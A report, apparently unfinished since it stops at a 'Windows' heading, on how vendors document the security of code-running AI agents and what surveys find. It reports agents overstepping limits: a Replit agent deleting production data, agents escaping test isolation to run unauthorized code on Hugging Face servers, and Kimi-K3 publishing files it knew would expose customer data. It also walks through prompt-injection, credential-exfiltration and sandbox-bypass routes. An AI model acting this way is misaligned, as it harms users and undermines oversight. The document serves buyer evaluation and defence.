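# What vendors disclose about the security of AI agents that run code

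## Agents that run code and the security properties at issue

A code-executing agent is a product that uses a language model to choose and run commands, or edit files, to carry out a task. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are among the best known. The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug or updating a library, in ordinary language. The model picks a command, software on the user's computer or in the cloud runs it, and the output goes back to the model. This cycle repeats until the task is done or the user steps in.

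Unlike a chatbot's bad advice, an agent's mistakes take effect at once, without anyone having to act on them. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases. In 2025 Replit acknowledged that its agent had deleted data from a production database. In July 2026 agents in OpenAI's internal security tests escaped their isolated environment and ran unauthorized code on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attackers are a further risk, because an agent reads a lot of text written by strangers, some of whom may want to redirect it.

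Buyers learn about the protections mainly from the vendor's product documentation, blog posts, and system cards. Developers publish a system card with a model or product to report its safety tests and their results. To understand any of these sources, a buyer has to know what each part of the product does.

### The model and the harness

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can output a request to run a command, but other software, called the harness, has to run it. The harness also gives the model tools and enforces permissions. Anthropic's glossary calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, instead describes an agent system as a generative model plus "scaffolding software". Some engineers use "scaffold" for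 the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs them, a distinction that Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) tries to clarify. The broad sense of "harness", which covers everything outside the model, is the useful one for security because the vendor can write, inspect and fix all of it like other software.

The same model can cause harm much more often in one harness than in another. Each of the 212 programming tasks in Feng and colleagues' benchmark contains a danger and has a harmless twin. The benchmark scores an agent only on tasks whose twin the agent completed in all four tries, and counts a task as compromised if any of four runs at the dangerous version caused harm that software could verify. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was compromised on 28.4% of tasks in Mini-SWE-agent, a bare-bones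 harness, and on 77.0% in Codex. It passed 96.2% of the harmless twins in both, so the gap doesn't come from one harness making it more competent.

The harness's instructions may be part of the explanation. Codex's instructions include a line telling the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the request, and Mini-SWE-agent's have no such line. In one Codex run, a different model, Kimi-K3, was asked to make internal files downloadable without a login. It wrote that the change would expose customer data and considered pausing, then cited the harness's no-approvals setting and published the files. In another Codex run of the same task, Kimi-K3 stopped.

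GLM-5.3 is an outlier, though. For the other ten models in the study, the best and worst harnesses differed by roughly 6 to 15 percentage points. Feng and colleagues had switched off Claude Code's permission checks and Codex's approvals and sandbox, so their figures reflect tools and instructions, not the protections a cautious user would leave on.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested those protections directly by holding the model fixed and toggling individual security settings in six harnesses. When a second model reviewed permission requests, 29.2% of the checks for attack effects came back positive, compared with 95.6% when requests were approved automatically without review. These figures come from only two programming tasks, each run ten times per setting in each harness.

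Which harness is safer can depend on the attack. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, a July 2026 paper, describes a test of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI with the same model and an identical repository. Claude Code did better on one attack because it pauses before running a command, and Copilot CLI did better on another because its built-in instructions stress security. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) attributes robustness mainly to harness design for most of the agents tested. Feng and colleagues' results better support a weaker claim, that the harness matters but the model does too. Within Claude Code alone, the share of compromised tasks ranged from 20.9% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 95.5% with a small Qwen model. A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of model, harness and settings, and a vendor who names only the model leaves out information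 the buyer needs.

### One session, step by step

Suppose a user downloads a stranger's repository (a folder with a project's code and history) and wants the agent to fix a bug in it.

Files in a repository downloaded from a stranger can affect the agent before the user types anything. Google's *Trusted Folders* lists what Gemini CLI looks for in a project folder: custom commands, connections to outside tool servers, packaged skills, settings that override the user's own, and hooks, which are scripts that can change the program's behavior. Vendors therefore offer a trust dialog, which asks the user whether to load these. This is a type of approval prompt, which asks the user to allow an action before the agent takes it. Once the session starts, the harness also gives the model the project's instruction file and recent history, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, and in a downloaded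 repository both come from the stranger.

Now the user asks for the fix. Anthropic says that an agent doing a job like this typically runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, makes edits, and runs the tests again.

When an agent reads source comments, error messages or documentation written by strangers, that text enters the model's input together with the user's request. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker places instructions in material the agent reads, such as a file or web page, so that the agent follows them.

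The steps that run code carry an older kind of risk. Running the project's tests executes the stranger's code, and on a laptop that code has the permissions of the user's account. Anthropic describes the agent's reach through the terminal as "Any command you could run". An approval prompt can show the user the test command first, but the command looks the same whether or not the tests are malicious, and a user who approves it approves whatever the code does.

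A sandbox limits the files and network addresses a command can reach, and the operating system or a virtual machine enforces those limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that test runners and package managers started by Codex inherit the same limits, so code written by strangers runs within them even if nobody has read it.

If the tests fail because a library is missing, the agent may try to install it. Installation needs the network, so if the sandbox blocks network access, the harness must refuse or ask for permission. Installation can also run code of its own. Feng and colleagues describe a malicious library that sends credentials away as it installs, while the agent's visible record shows only an ordinary command and a success message.

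Finally, the agent edits the faulty file. Claude Code saves a copy first so the user can undo the edit, but Anthropic warns that changes to databases, deployments or other remote systems can't be undone this way. If the user then asks the agent to send the fix to a shared server, the agent uses the user's login there too.

In a cloud session the steps are the same, but the commands run on a machine the vendor manages. The agent cannot access the user's laptop, so the main question becomes which code, secrets and network connections the vendor has made available to it on that machine.

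### What a buyer would want to know

The session raises seven questions. The most basic is which files the agent can read and change, inside and outside the project folder, and by which routes. A product may protect two routes in different ways. According to Anthropic's May 2026 documentation, Claude Code's sandbox restricts shell commands and the programs they start, while permission rules govern the built-in tools for reading and editing files. A buyer who hears that "the agent is sandboxed" still needs to know which tools the sandbox covers.

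Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues for treating limits on network access and file access together. A hijacked agent could send private keys to an attacker if its network access were unrestricted. Restricting only the network would not be enough, because the agent could tamper with files to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

Access to credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) has to be assessed separately, because a stolen key can keep working from the attacker's computer after the session has ended. Some designs keep the key away from the agent altogether. For cloud sessions that it hosts, Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub credentials on its own servers and gives the session's machine a short-lived substitute. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, secrets for Codex in the cloud are available while the environment is being set up and are removed before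 the agent starts work.

Agents also differ in who approves their actions: the user, a rule written in advance, an automated reviewer (a second model that approves or refuses actions in place of the user), or nobody. OpenAI distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what is technically possible, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask. They fail in different ways, since a sandbox can have a vulnerability and a person who approves requests all day may stop reading them.

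Resistance to prompt injection is harder to pin down. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing it with an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack because a database can treat commands and data differently, but a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and has no built-in division between instructions and information. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges, and he thinks there's a good chance the problem will never be properly fixed. He advises designers to limit the agent's actions from outside the model, and buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop"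 prompt injection. If he is right, resistance is a matter of degree, and the agent's access to files, network and credentials determines how much damage a successful attack can do.

Logging affects whether anyone can find out afterwards what happened. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company keeps agent logs for its own use of Codex so that it can audit what the agent did. A buyer would ask what the log contains, where it is stored and who can change it. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. This makes review easier, but a command with the user's full rights could alter the file. Even a perfect record of the agent's commands can miss what those commands did, as the malicious library above shows.

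The last question is how the vendor handles reported flaws. Anthropic asks people who find flaws to report them through HackerOne, a platform for such reports, and to wait to publish until it has had time to act. Customers, in turn, need a security advisory, which is a public notice that a product had a vulnerability. Advisories often include a CVE number, which identifies the vulnerability in the common public catalogue. Without an advisory, a customer on an old version may never learn that it was exposed.

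All seven answers depend on a threat model, a statement of which attackers and which failures a protection covers. In Feng and colleagues' threat model, the danger comes either from the user's own request or from text planted in files, documentation, search results or command output, and an attack counts only if the specified harm happens. Vendors sometimes state such limits in passing, which is more useful than a general promise of safety. OpenAI notes that Codex's check on website names reduces the risk from one way of disguising a private address but does not eliminate it, and tells users who expect hostile name servers to add their own controls.

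### Three kinds of claim

Vendors' statements about these properties fall into three kinds, and each needs different evidence.

A design claim is about what the product can or cannot do, such as that commands cannot write outside a folder. Such a claim covers every case, so a single counterexample refutes it. *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, from the code-analysis company Sonar, describes two flaws that would have let an attacker get past Claude Code's trust dialog. Anthropic had patched both by 16 December 2025. Confirming a design claim is slower because it takes access to the source code or the enforced rules, plus attempts to do the forbidden thing. The result holds only for the version, operating system and settings tested. OpenAI makes such testing easier by shipping a command that runs any program under the Codex sandbox, so users can see what it blocks.

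A vendor's wording can also affect how strong a protection appears. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that Claude Code's write operations were "strictly confined to the project scope". By November 2026 it described the folder boundary in Manual mode as "a permission prompt" and said that a command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. The mechanism may have been much the same, since the older page also allowed exceptions with explicit permission, but a reader of that page could easily have mistaken a permission prompt for a fixed barrier. *Beyond permission prompts* makes an even stronger claim, that with sandboxing "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". Anthropic's sandbox documentation of May 2026 is more careful, warning that permission to contact a broad domain can allow data to leave the sandbox.

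A measured claim gives a number, usually an attack success rate, which is the share of either attack attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. The distinction matters because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. That chance is 34% for four attempts at 10% each and 63% for 100 attempts at 1% each. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to earlier results, may do better. Even zero successes in 100 independent attempts is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as about 3%.

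To confirm a measured claim, someone else has to repeat the test and get a similar figure. They can do this only if the vendor publishes the unit, the number of tries, the model, the harness version, the settings and the kind of attacker. A markedly different result under the same conditions would refute the claim. The figure also has to measure the security property at issue. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but that figure measures interruptions, not attacks.

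A process claim is about something the vendor did or had done, such as having an outside firm test the product or an auditor certify the company. Anthropic, for example, points customers to a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate, which concern an organization's controls and security management. Both can be genuine without showing whether a command can reach outside its folder. A buyer can confirm a process claim with the report itself, including the tester's name, the dates, the versions and the scope. The claim is false if the work never took place, and it loses most of its value to a buyer if the scope left out the agent. Third-party testing is done by a body other than the vendor, but the vendor may still pay for it or control publication, so a buyer should ask about both. Some process claims are useful because the vendor states their limits. Anthropic reviews outside tool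 connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, and states that it does not security-audit them.

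## What surveys find about disclosure across products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed survey of what vendors disclose about their agents. They recorded public information about 30 products as of 31 December 2025, released the results in February 2026 and presented a revised paper at a peer-reviewed conference in June. They found plenty of information about features, prices and companies, but found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields. They read documents and did not test the products, so a buyer cannot use the Index to judge whether a protection works.

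### Which products the Index covers

Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates, which they found by asking AI research tools for significant agents and comparing the answers with other lists. To qualify, a product had to do most of a task without supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own toward a high-level goal, change things on a computer with tools it selected, and handle loosely worded instructions across different tasks. It also needed at least one of three signs of importance: 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars (a measure of popularity among programmers), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer already prominent in certain industry bodies, safety commitments or transparency rankings. The product also had to be publicly available and usable without software engineering skills.

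The inclusion rule that matters most for agents that run code is that a product had to be general-purpose. The survey excludes agents that only write code, including GitHub Copilot, but includes Claude Code because people can use it to do many kinds of work through code. Cursor, Windsurf, Devin, Cline and Replit's agent were candidates, but none is among the final 30. The survey therefore does not cover the agent involved in the Replit database deletion, the kind of failure a buyer would worry about.

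Of the 30 products, 12 are chat products, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which are in this group because users type requests to them. Five are browser agents, which operate websites, computers or phones, and 13 are enterprise platforms, on which companies build agents for office work. Only four of the 30, by the survey's count, are command-line agents that work through file edits and terminal commands. Percentages for all 30 therefore mostly describe other kinds of software, and the entries for individual coding tools are more useful to a buyer.

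### How the team filled in the fields

The survey has 45 fields for each product, or 1,350 in all. Four of the 45 record why the product qualified for inclusion. The rest cover the product, its developer, its technical design, the user's control over it, its interactions with websites and other software, and its safety.

Seven of the authors filled these in from documentation, websites, demonstrations, published papers and company policies. Each completed the same fields for every product, so that one person's definition of sandboxing, for example, would apply to all of them. At least one other annotator then reviewed each entry. The reviewers found discrepancies in 37 fields, fewer than 3%, which the team resolved by discussion. The low rate is encouraging, though reviewers who could see a colleague's answer probably disagreed less often than they would have if they had filled in the fields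 independently. The team also had GPT-5.2 search the web for errors and checked its suggestions by hand.

Staufer and colleagues also gave vendors a chance to correct their entries, emailing them on 12 December 2025 and asking for comments by 11 January. Only 23% responded, and the team received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 entries. Most of the Index therefore relies on what outsiders could find, without confirmation from the vendors.

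The team used "None found" when its annotators found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that something was absent. The annotators did not run experiments, and even for open-source agents they read the documentation rather than the code. Codex and Gemini CLI both have open-source harnesses, so a later survey could check some of their design claims against the code.

### Where the blanks are

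Safety fields make up 18% of all fields in the Index but 59% of the 227 empty ones. Enterprise platforms have the highest share of empty safety fields at 66% (69 of 104), followed by browser agents at 60% (24 of 40) and chat products at 44% (42 of 96). Claude Code is the only product with information in all eight safety fields. Manus and Moonshot AI's agent have the fewest filled, with one each.

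| Safety field | What the annotators looked for | Result for the 30 products |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Built-in measures against harmful actions | No documentation for 9 |
| Sandboxing | Whether the agent runs in a virtual machine, locally or elsewhere | Documentation for 9 |
| Risk evaluation | The kinds of risk the developer assessed | No separate count |
| Safety evaluations | The developer's own tests and their results | No results for 25 |
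| Third-party testing | Outside tests of the agent, excluding general compliance audits | No information for 23 |
| Benchmarks | Capability scores reported by the developer | Scores for 9 |
| Bug bounty | A programme through which outsiders can report flaws | Programmes for 18 |
| Known incidents | Incidents or reported vulnerabilities in 2025 | Records for 8 |

Vendors publish claims about their processes much more often than measurements. Up to 25 of the products list a compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, and 18 have a bug bounty or disclosure programme. Developers have published results from their own safety tests for only five. Enterprise vendors especially tend to treat safety as compliance and data security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish more, but the system cards that Staufer and colleagues found for seven of the products focus on catastrophic risks, autonomy and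 misuse, rather than on questions a buyer might have, such as whether a command can write outside the project folder.

Some of the Index's other fields are relevant to a buyer's questions. Three of the command-line agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Ten of the 30 products show detailed records of the agent's actions. Twenty document a way to pause or stop the agent, but four products that can run on their own lack one. Seven consumer products describe defences against prompt injection. The Index has no field for credentials, so a buyer cannot use it to find out which vendors keep keys and passwords away from the agent.

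More autonomous products do not necessarily come with more safety information. The AI Agent Index's website summary, *Further Details*, counts 13 products with what it calls frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of them disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Perplexity's browser agent Comet gives users little opportunity to intervene while it works through a request. The Index team found no safety evaluation, outside testing or description of a sandbox for it.

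### What a filled field can show

A filled field means only that the annotators found something to record. The information may be false or concern the wrong product, and the product may still be insecure. The entry for Claude Code, the best-documented product in the Index, has problems of all three kinds.

Four of the eight safety fields in the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry point to the same document, the system card for the model Claude Opus 4.5. The fields on risk evaluation and internal testing cite its section on agentic misuse, the field on outside testing cites a tool-use benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and the benchmark field only points to the card. The team's instructions were not to count tests of a model alone as tests of an agent unless they were properly contextualized. The section on agentic misuse may meet that standard. But the V3AST-Bench results showed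 how much a model's safety can depend on the harness, so a buyer can't assume that the card's results hold for Claude Code with its own tools, instructions and permissions.

The sandboxing field has a different weakness. It describes the starting folder and its contents as a fixed limit on what Claude Code can change, whereas Anthropic's later documentation describes that boundary as a permission prompt. The annotators recorded the vendor's public statements, as they set out to do, but a reader who relies on the entry alone will overestimate the protection. The field does mention that the user has to turn the sandbox on, which a buyer needs to know.

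The incident field is the hardest to interpret. For Claude Code, it lists an espionage campaign that attackers conducted with AI. This is a misuse of the product, and a customer can learn little from it about whether someone could attack them through Claude Code. The AI Agent Index's *Codex* entry has "None found", but Adversa AI's *OpenAI Codex Agent Security Risks*, a product rating from a security company, lists three vulnerabilities in Codex with 2025 CVE numbers. Two let commands get past the sandbox, and the third let a malicious project configuration run commands. "None found" therefore doesn't mean that Codex has a clean record. The annotators may have missed the vulnerabilities, or the details may have become public too late to be included.

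This field also distorts the comparison between products, because outsiders supply much of its content. Manus has information in only one safety field and is among the eight products with known incidents, so its one filled field seems to be a security problem. Under this count, a product can appear more transparent because someone found a security problem in it. The benchmark field also counts toward the total, although it records how capable the agent is. The number of filled safety fields is therefore only a rough measure of what the vendor has disclosed about safety.

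### What an empty field can show

For a buyer, the clearest use of the blanks is as questions for the vendor. A blank doesn't establish that the vendor failed to do the work. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public material and may have missed internal evaluations and risk management. Of the five products from companies incorporated in China, only one has a published safety framework. The team makes the same allowance for these products, even though it looked at documents in Chinese as well as English.

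Some blanks matter more than others. HubSpot's Breeze agents work mainly with a company's internal databases and customer records, a narrow range of actions that the survey calls a "natural sandbox". A missing description of operating-system isolation is less worrying there than it would be for an agent that runs commands on a laptop. Enterprise platforms also often leave customers to configure protections. For seven of the 13 enterprise platforms, the survey found options for setting up guardrails but no sandboxing or containment. This reliance on customers partly explains the high rate of blanks among enterprise products, although it leaves customers to configure protections without much guidance.

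Developers may have thoroughly tested some of the 25 products that have no published safety results, but buyers can't tell which ones, so unpublished tests don't help them compare products.

### Counts that do not fit together

Several of the paper's numbers conflict. An earlier version by Staufer and colleagues counted 133 empty safety fields, including 67 of 104 for browser agents and 25 of 40 for enterprise agents. Those two labels must be swapped, because each product has eight fields, so the five browser agents have 40 and the 13 enterprise products have 104. A University of Cambridge press release of 20 February 2026, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, repeated the error and reported that browser agents had the highest rate of missing safety information, at 64%. The revised paper corrects the labels and gives enterprise products the highest rate. It also raises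 the total number of empty fields in the Index from 198 to 227 and the number of products with known incidents from five to eight.

The AI Agent Index gives two different counts of products with their own system cards. Its findings list four: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a "dedicated" card, which most likely means a separate document. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is a separate document, but Codex launched with OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), and the Claude Code entry relies on the card for Opus 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is also not among the 30 products listed on the Index's website, though the entry for Gemini, Google's chat assistant, draws on the safety measures of Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

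None of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI had its own system card by the stricter count. Even a card that names the product may describe a different version of that product. OpenAI's launch addendum covers a cloud service in which each agent runs in its own container without internet access, but the Index describes the version of Codex that runs in a terminal on the user's machine.

Of the 30 products, 23 have no information about third-party testing, so seven must have some. Staufer and colleagues say that only three have documented tests: Anthropic's Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. Claude Code must be one of the other four, since all its safety fields contain something. HubSpot Breeze may be another. Its vendor reports that a firm called PacketLabs carried out a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, but publishes neither the method nor the results. The share of products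 with third-party testing is therefore 23% if any mention counts and 10% if only the three documented cases count.

The counts in the table raise a similar doubt. If every product listed as lacking documentation, results or records had an empty field, seven of the rows would account for 133 of the 135 blanks (9 + 21 + 25 + 23 + 21 + 12 + 22), leaving only two for risk evaluation. Then 28 vendors would have published something about which risks they assessed, which is hard to believe when 25 of the products have no published results. The survey probably uses a stricter test in its text than in its count of blanks, so that a vague remark about isolation fills the sandboxing field without counting as documented sandboxing. If so, more than 135 safety fields lack useful information.

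All of these counts support the main finding that most products lack published safety tests, and the difference between 133 and 135 blanks is trivial. The conflicts between counts matter when someone quotes a single figure, such as the number of agents with outside testing, as if it had one clear meaning.

### The 2024 edition

The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covered more systems in less depth, with 33 fields for each of 67 systems as of 31 December 2024. The researchers found a public safety policy for 13 systems, internal safety evaluations for 5 and external ones for 6. Developers were much more open about documentation, which was public for 47 systems, and code, which was published for 33.

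The two editions are not good evidence of a trend in disclosure, because the sample changed completely between them. Five of 67 systems (about 7%) had public internal safety evaluations in 2024, and five of 30 products (about 17%) had published results in 2025. But the 2024 edition included 18 academic projects, while the 2025 criteria favour prominent companies. Large companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were already responsible for most of the formal safety testing that Casper and colleagues found, so removing smaller developers would raise the percentage even if nobody had published anything new.

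The questions changed as well. Only nine fields carried over unaltered, 16 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and 16 were new. The trend in outside testing also depends on the disputed count, because the figure was 9% in 2024 and either 10% or 23% in 2025. The response rate from developers fell from 36% to 23%, but Staufer and colleagues attribute this to the academic groups in the first edition, which had been quick to reply.

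The older edition has one advantage for readers interested in code-executing agents, since 50 of its 67 systems specialized in software engineering or computer use, although it left out tools that could only propose fixes to code. The two editions are best treated as separate surveys because they covered different products and used largely different questions. Both found that developers publish far more about what their agents can do than about how they tested them for safety.

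Casper and colleagues also worried that developers might "game" an index through perfunctory or selective disclosure, and partly for that reason they declined to produce a scorecard. The 2025 paper comes closer to a scorecard because it names the products with the most and the least safety information. A good result could take little effort. In the Claude Code entry, for example, a single link to a model's system card accounts for half of the safety fields.

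### Other evidence from 2026

The 2025 edition is still the latest on the AI Agent Index website, so its market data is almost a year old. Vendors have since changed their products and documentation. The revised paper corrected some counts but kept the same cutoff date.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines AI FactSheets, the standard forms that vendors fill in about their products for a coalition of US public agencies. Its researchers interviewed people at vendors and agencies, analysed completed forms and held a workshop. The study covers public-sector AI in general, but the same approach might explain why agent vendors leave so much out. It could also reveal what they choose to leave out and whether buyers use the information they get, neither of which can be determined from the Index because it relies on finished documents.

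Adversa AI's ratings are closer to a survey of code-executing agents, because the company rates each product separately and considers attacks and default settings. The ratings need some caution, since Adversa AI works in AI security and uses its own scale. *Claude Code Agent Security Risks* gives Claude Code 3 points out of 15 for its defences, because sandboxing is optional and the only default controls that earn any points are approval prompts and basic telemetry. The Index, by contrast, has information about Claude Code in every safety field. Both assessments can be right, because documenting a sandbox is enough to fill a field, even if most users never switch it on.

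## What product documentation says about sandboxes, file access and network access

Claude Code's local sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on, according to Anthropic's documentation of October 2026. As of late November, its *Choose a sandbox environment* still describes isolation as opt-in for individual developers. Without the sandbox, a shell command that gets past the permission rules runs with all of the user's rights over files and the network.

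By default, Codex runs local commands in a sandbox that limits writes to the project the user is working in and keeps the network off, according to OpenAI's documentation of June 2026. OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language guide to permissions from September 2026, describes the same default mode, in which Codex asks before using the internet or going outside the workspace.

A buyer could easily miss this difference because both products enforce their sandboxes with the same tools. On a Mac, both use Seatbelt, which is part of macOS. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, an open-source program that starts another program with a restricted view of the computer. A buyer can't infer the defaults of Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot or other agents from these two.

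### What a command can write

The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, so they hold even if a command does more than its name suggests or an attacker has misled the model.

Both products let sandboxed commands write to almost the same places. A Claude Code command can write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. A Codex command can write to the workspace, which includes temporary folders such as /tmp. If the project isn't under version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode, presumably because the user would have no earlier version to go back to.

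Even inside the writable area, Claude Code denies writes to its settings and hooks, to shell startup files, and to the parts of a Git folder that can run code. Anthropic explains that a command able to edit the agent's own settings could grant itself permissions, or add a hook that Claude Code would later run outside the sandbox. Users can't exempt one of these paths without turning off file isolation altogether.

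Codex makes the whole .git folder read-only. It does the same for .codex and .agents, but only if they exist as directories, and OpenAI doesn't document what happens in a project that doesn't have them yet. On Linux, when a protected file is missing, Claude Code puts an empty, read-only placeholder in its location while a command runs.

Sandboxes and limits on file and network access don't protect the project itself, because the agent's job is to change code that people will later run, usually outside any sandbox. For this reason, as of July 2026, OpenAI's *Permissions* tells users to treat changes to scripts, build steps and package hooks as sensitive.

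### What a command can connect to

Claude Code and Codex control network access quite differently. On Linux, a sandboxed Claude Code command can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox on the user's machine and checks the name of each requested site against a list of allowed sites. The list starts empty. When a command needs a new site, Claude Code asks the user for approval, though in some modes an automated reviewer decides instead. Programs that don't use the proxy, such as most database drivers, can't connect even to sites on the list.

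Codex has no list of permitted sites by default because it has no network access. OpenAI describes two settings for users who need access, for instance to download a library. One turns the network on, and the other sends commands through a proxy with a list of permitted sites. The proxy is off by default, so a user who changes only the first setting gives every command unrestricted outbound access. Codex's default is therefore stricter than sandboxed Claude Code's, but a Codex user who turns on only the network to install a package may end up with much less protection than a sandboxed Claude Code user who approves one site.

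When Claude Code runs in the mode that skips permission prompts, commands can connect to sites outside its list unless the user has also chosen a strict setting. Anthropic also acknowledges that a program may be able to disguise its real destination, because the proxy relies on the site name that the command supplies and by default doesn't look inside encrypted traffic. Organizations that need a stronger guarantee can substitute their own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic.

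Claude Code's built-in tool for fetching web pages runs outside the sandbox, and the list of sites that applies to commands doesn't limit it. Codex's web search also works when commands have no network access, but by default it returns results from an index OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection from arbitrary live pages, but that users should still treat the results as untrusted. When a user gives Codex full access, the default changes to live search.

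### What a command can read

Neither sandbox does much to limit which files an agent can read. By default, Claude Code can read the entire computer except for certain denied directories, and Anthropic warns that this includes files containing credentials. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, by Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer who worked on that sandbox, says Codex can read files "almost anywhere" in its default mode. A hijacked agent could therefore read a private key under either default, and only the network controls could stop it from sending the key to the attacker.

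Users of Claude Code can close this gap, but they have to know which files to protect because the product has no built-in list of credentials. They can block reads of particular files, remove particular environment variables (values that programs inherit when they start), or use one broader setting to block reads outside the working folders.

A user can also mask a credential. Claude Code then gives the command a placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real value when the command sends a request to an approved site. The command can therefore log in without holding a password or key that an attacker could steal. Masking requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. On macOS, masking works only for environment variables, and Claude Code blocks access to credential files instead. On Linux, a user can write a search pattern to specify which part of a file is secret. If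 the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default lets commands read the real file.

Codex users can block reads with permission profiles, a feature that was still in beta in July 2026. A profile can deny access to the folder that holds SSH keys, for example, or to all files whose names end in .env, which often contain passwords. OpenAI says that profiles don't combine with the older sandbox settings. If an older setting appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex uses the older settings instead of the default profile. A line in one file could therefore disable a rule in another that protects a user's keys. OpenAI also says that on Linux and Windows, Codex may have to search for matching files before the sandbox starts, down to a depth the user chooses. A password file deeper than that would presumably remain readable.

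### What runs outside the boundary

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, so blocking a file in the sandbox settings doesn't stop the built-in Read tool from opening it. Hooks and local MCP servers, which connect the agent to other tools and data, run with the user's full access. OpenAI says Codex's sandbox, by contrast, covers both commands and built-in file operations. Codex has separate controls for app connectors, MCP servers, and the features that operate a browser or the whole desktop.

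According to its documentation, Claude Code may also retry a command outside the sandbox if the command fails inside it. In Manual mode, the user sees a prompt that identifies the command as unsandboxed. But if the user has written a rule that allows the command, the rule also covers the retry and no prompt appears. Someone who allowed a download tool because it was in the sandbox may not realize that the permission also applies outside it. A single setting turns off these retries.

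The other way is a list of excluded commands. A command on the list normally runs outside, but it stays in the sandbox if, for example, Claude chains it to a command that isn't on the list. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice shows which tools are likely to end up on the list:

- Docker, which builds and runs containers, doesn't work in the sandbox.
- On macOS, command-line tools for GitHub, Google Cloud and Terraform may fail to make secure connections.
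- Git can't reach servers over SSH on macOS.
- Most database drivers fail on every platform.

Anthropic suggests excluding each of these tools from the sandbox, though some have alternatives. Developers also use these tools to change servers, databases and shared code. Anthropic notes that an excluded tool runs with the user's full access, which for the cloud tools includes stored credentials. The sandbox may therefore cover a developer's routine commands but not the ones that could do the most damage. How often this happens depends on the team's tools, and neither vendor publishes figures on how many commands run outside the sandbox.

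A project's own settings file can also loosen the sandbox, for example by adding excluded commands, unless an administrator or a launch option has made the sandbox binding. This matters for repositories downloaded from strangers. The project can't turn off file isolation entirely. Until version 2.1.285, a project's settings could also override a user's decision to forbid retries outside the sandbox. Many of the protections on Anthropic's page require a minimum version, so a company that holds back updates may not have them.

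Codex similarly lets a user approve a request to go beyond the sandbox, or write rules that let commands starting with specified text run outside it. It also has a mode with no sandbox or approvals, which OpenAI labels "not recommended".

### When the sandbox cannot start

If the sandbox can't start because software is missing or the operating system doesn't support it, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default. To prevent this, an administrator has to set `failIfUnavailable`, which makes Claude Code exit at startup. Anthropic recommends this setting for organizations that require sandboxing. It also gives users commands to test whether the sandbox is working. Users have to ask Claude to run these, because commands they type directly usually run outside the sandbox.

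Anthropic's other sandboxing tool, the sandbox runtime, is a separate package still in research preview. It sandboxes the whole Claude Code program, including file tools, hooks and MCP servers. When its settings file is missing, it is stricter than the first tool and starts with the network blocked and almost nothing writable. If the file is invalid, it does not start.

On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if Seatbelt can't enforce the selected policy. On Linux, it uses the first copy of bubblewrap it finds on the machine, or a bundled helper if there is none. It warns the user at startup if bubblewrap is missing or the helper can't create the isolation it needs. OpenAI says that restricted containers can force Codex onto compatibility paths, where it refuses some detailed policies it can't enforce. It's unclear how much weaker these paths are.

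Both vendors' sandboxes have trouble running inside containers, where the operating system often blocks a second layer of isolation. Anthropic offers a weaker mode, which it says "considerably weakens security". OpenAI suggests turning off Codex's sandbox and relying on the container. It warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials, and advises using this setup only with trusted repositories.

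### Windows

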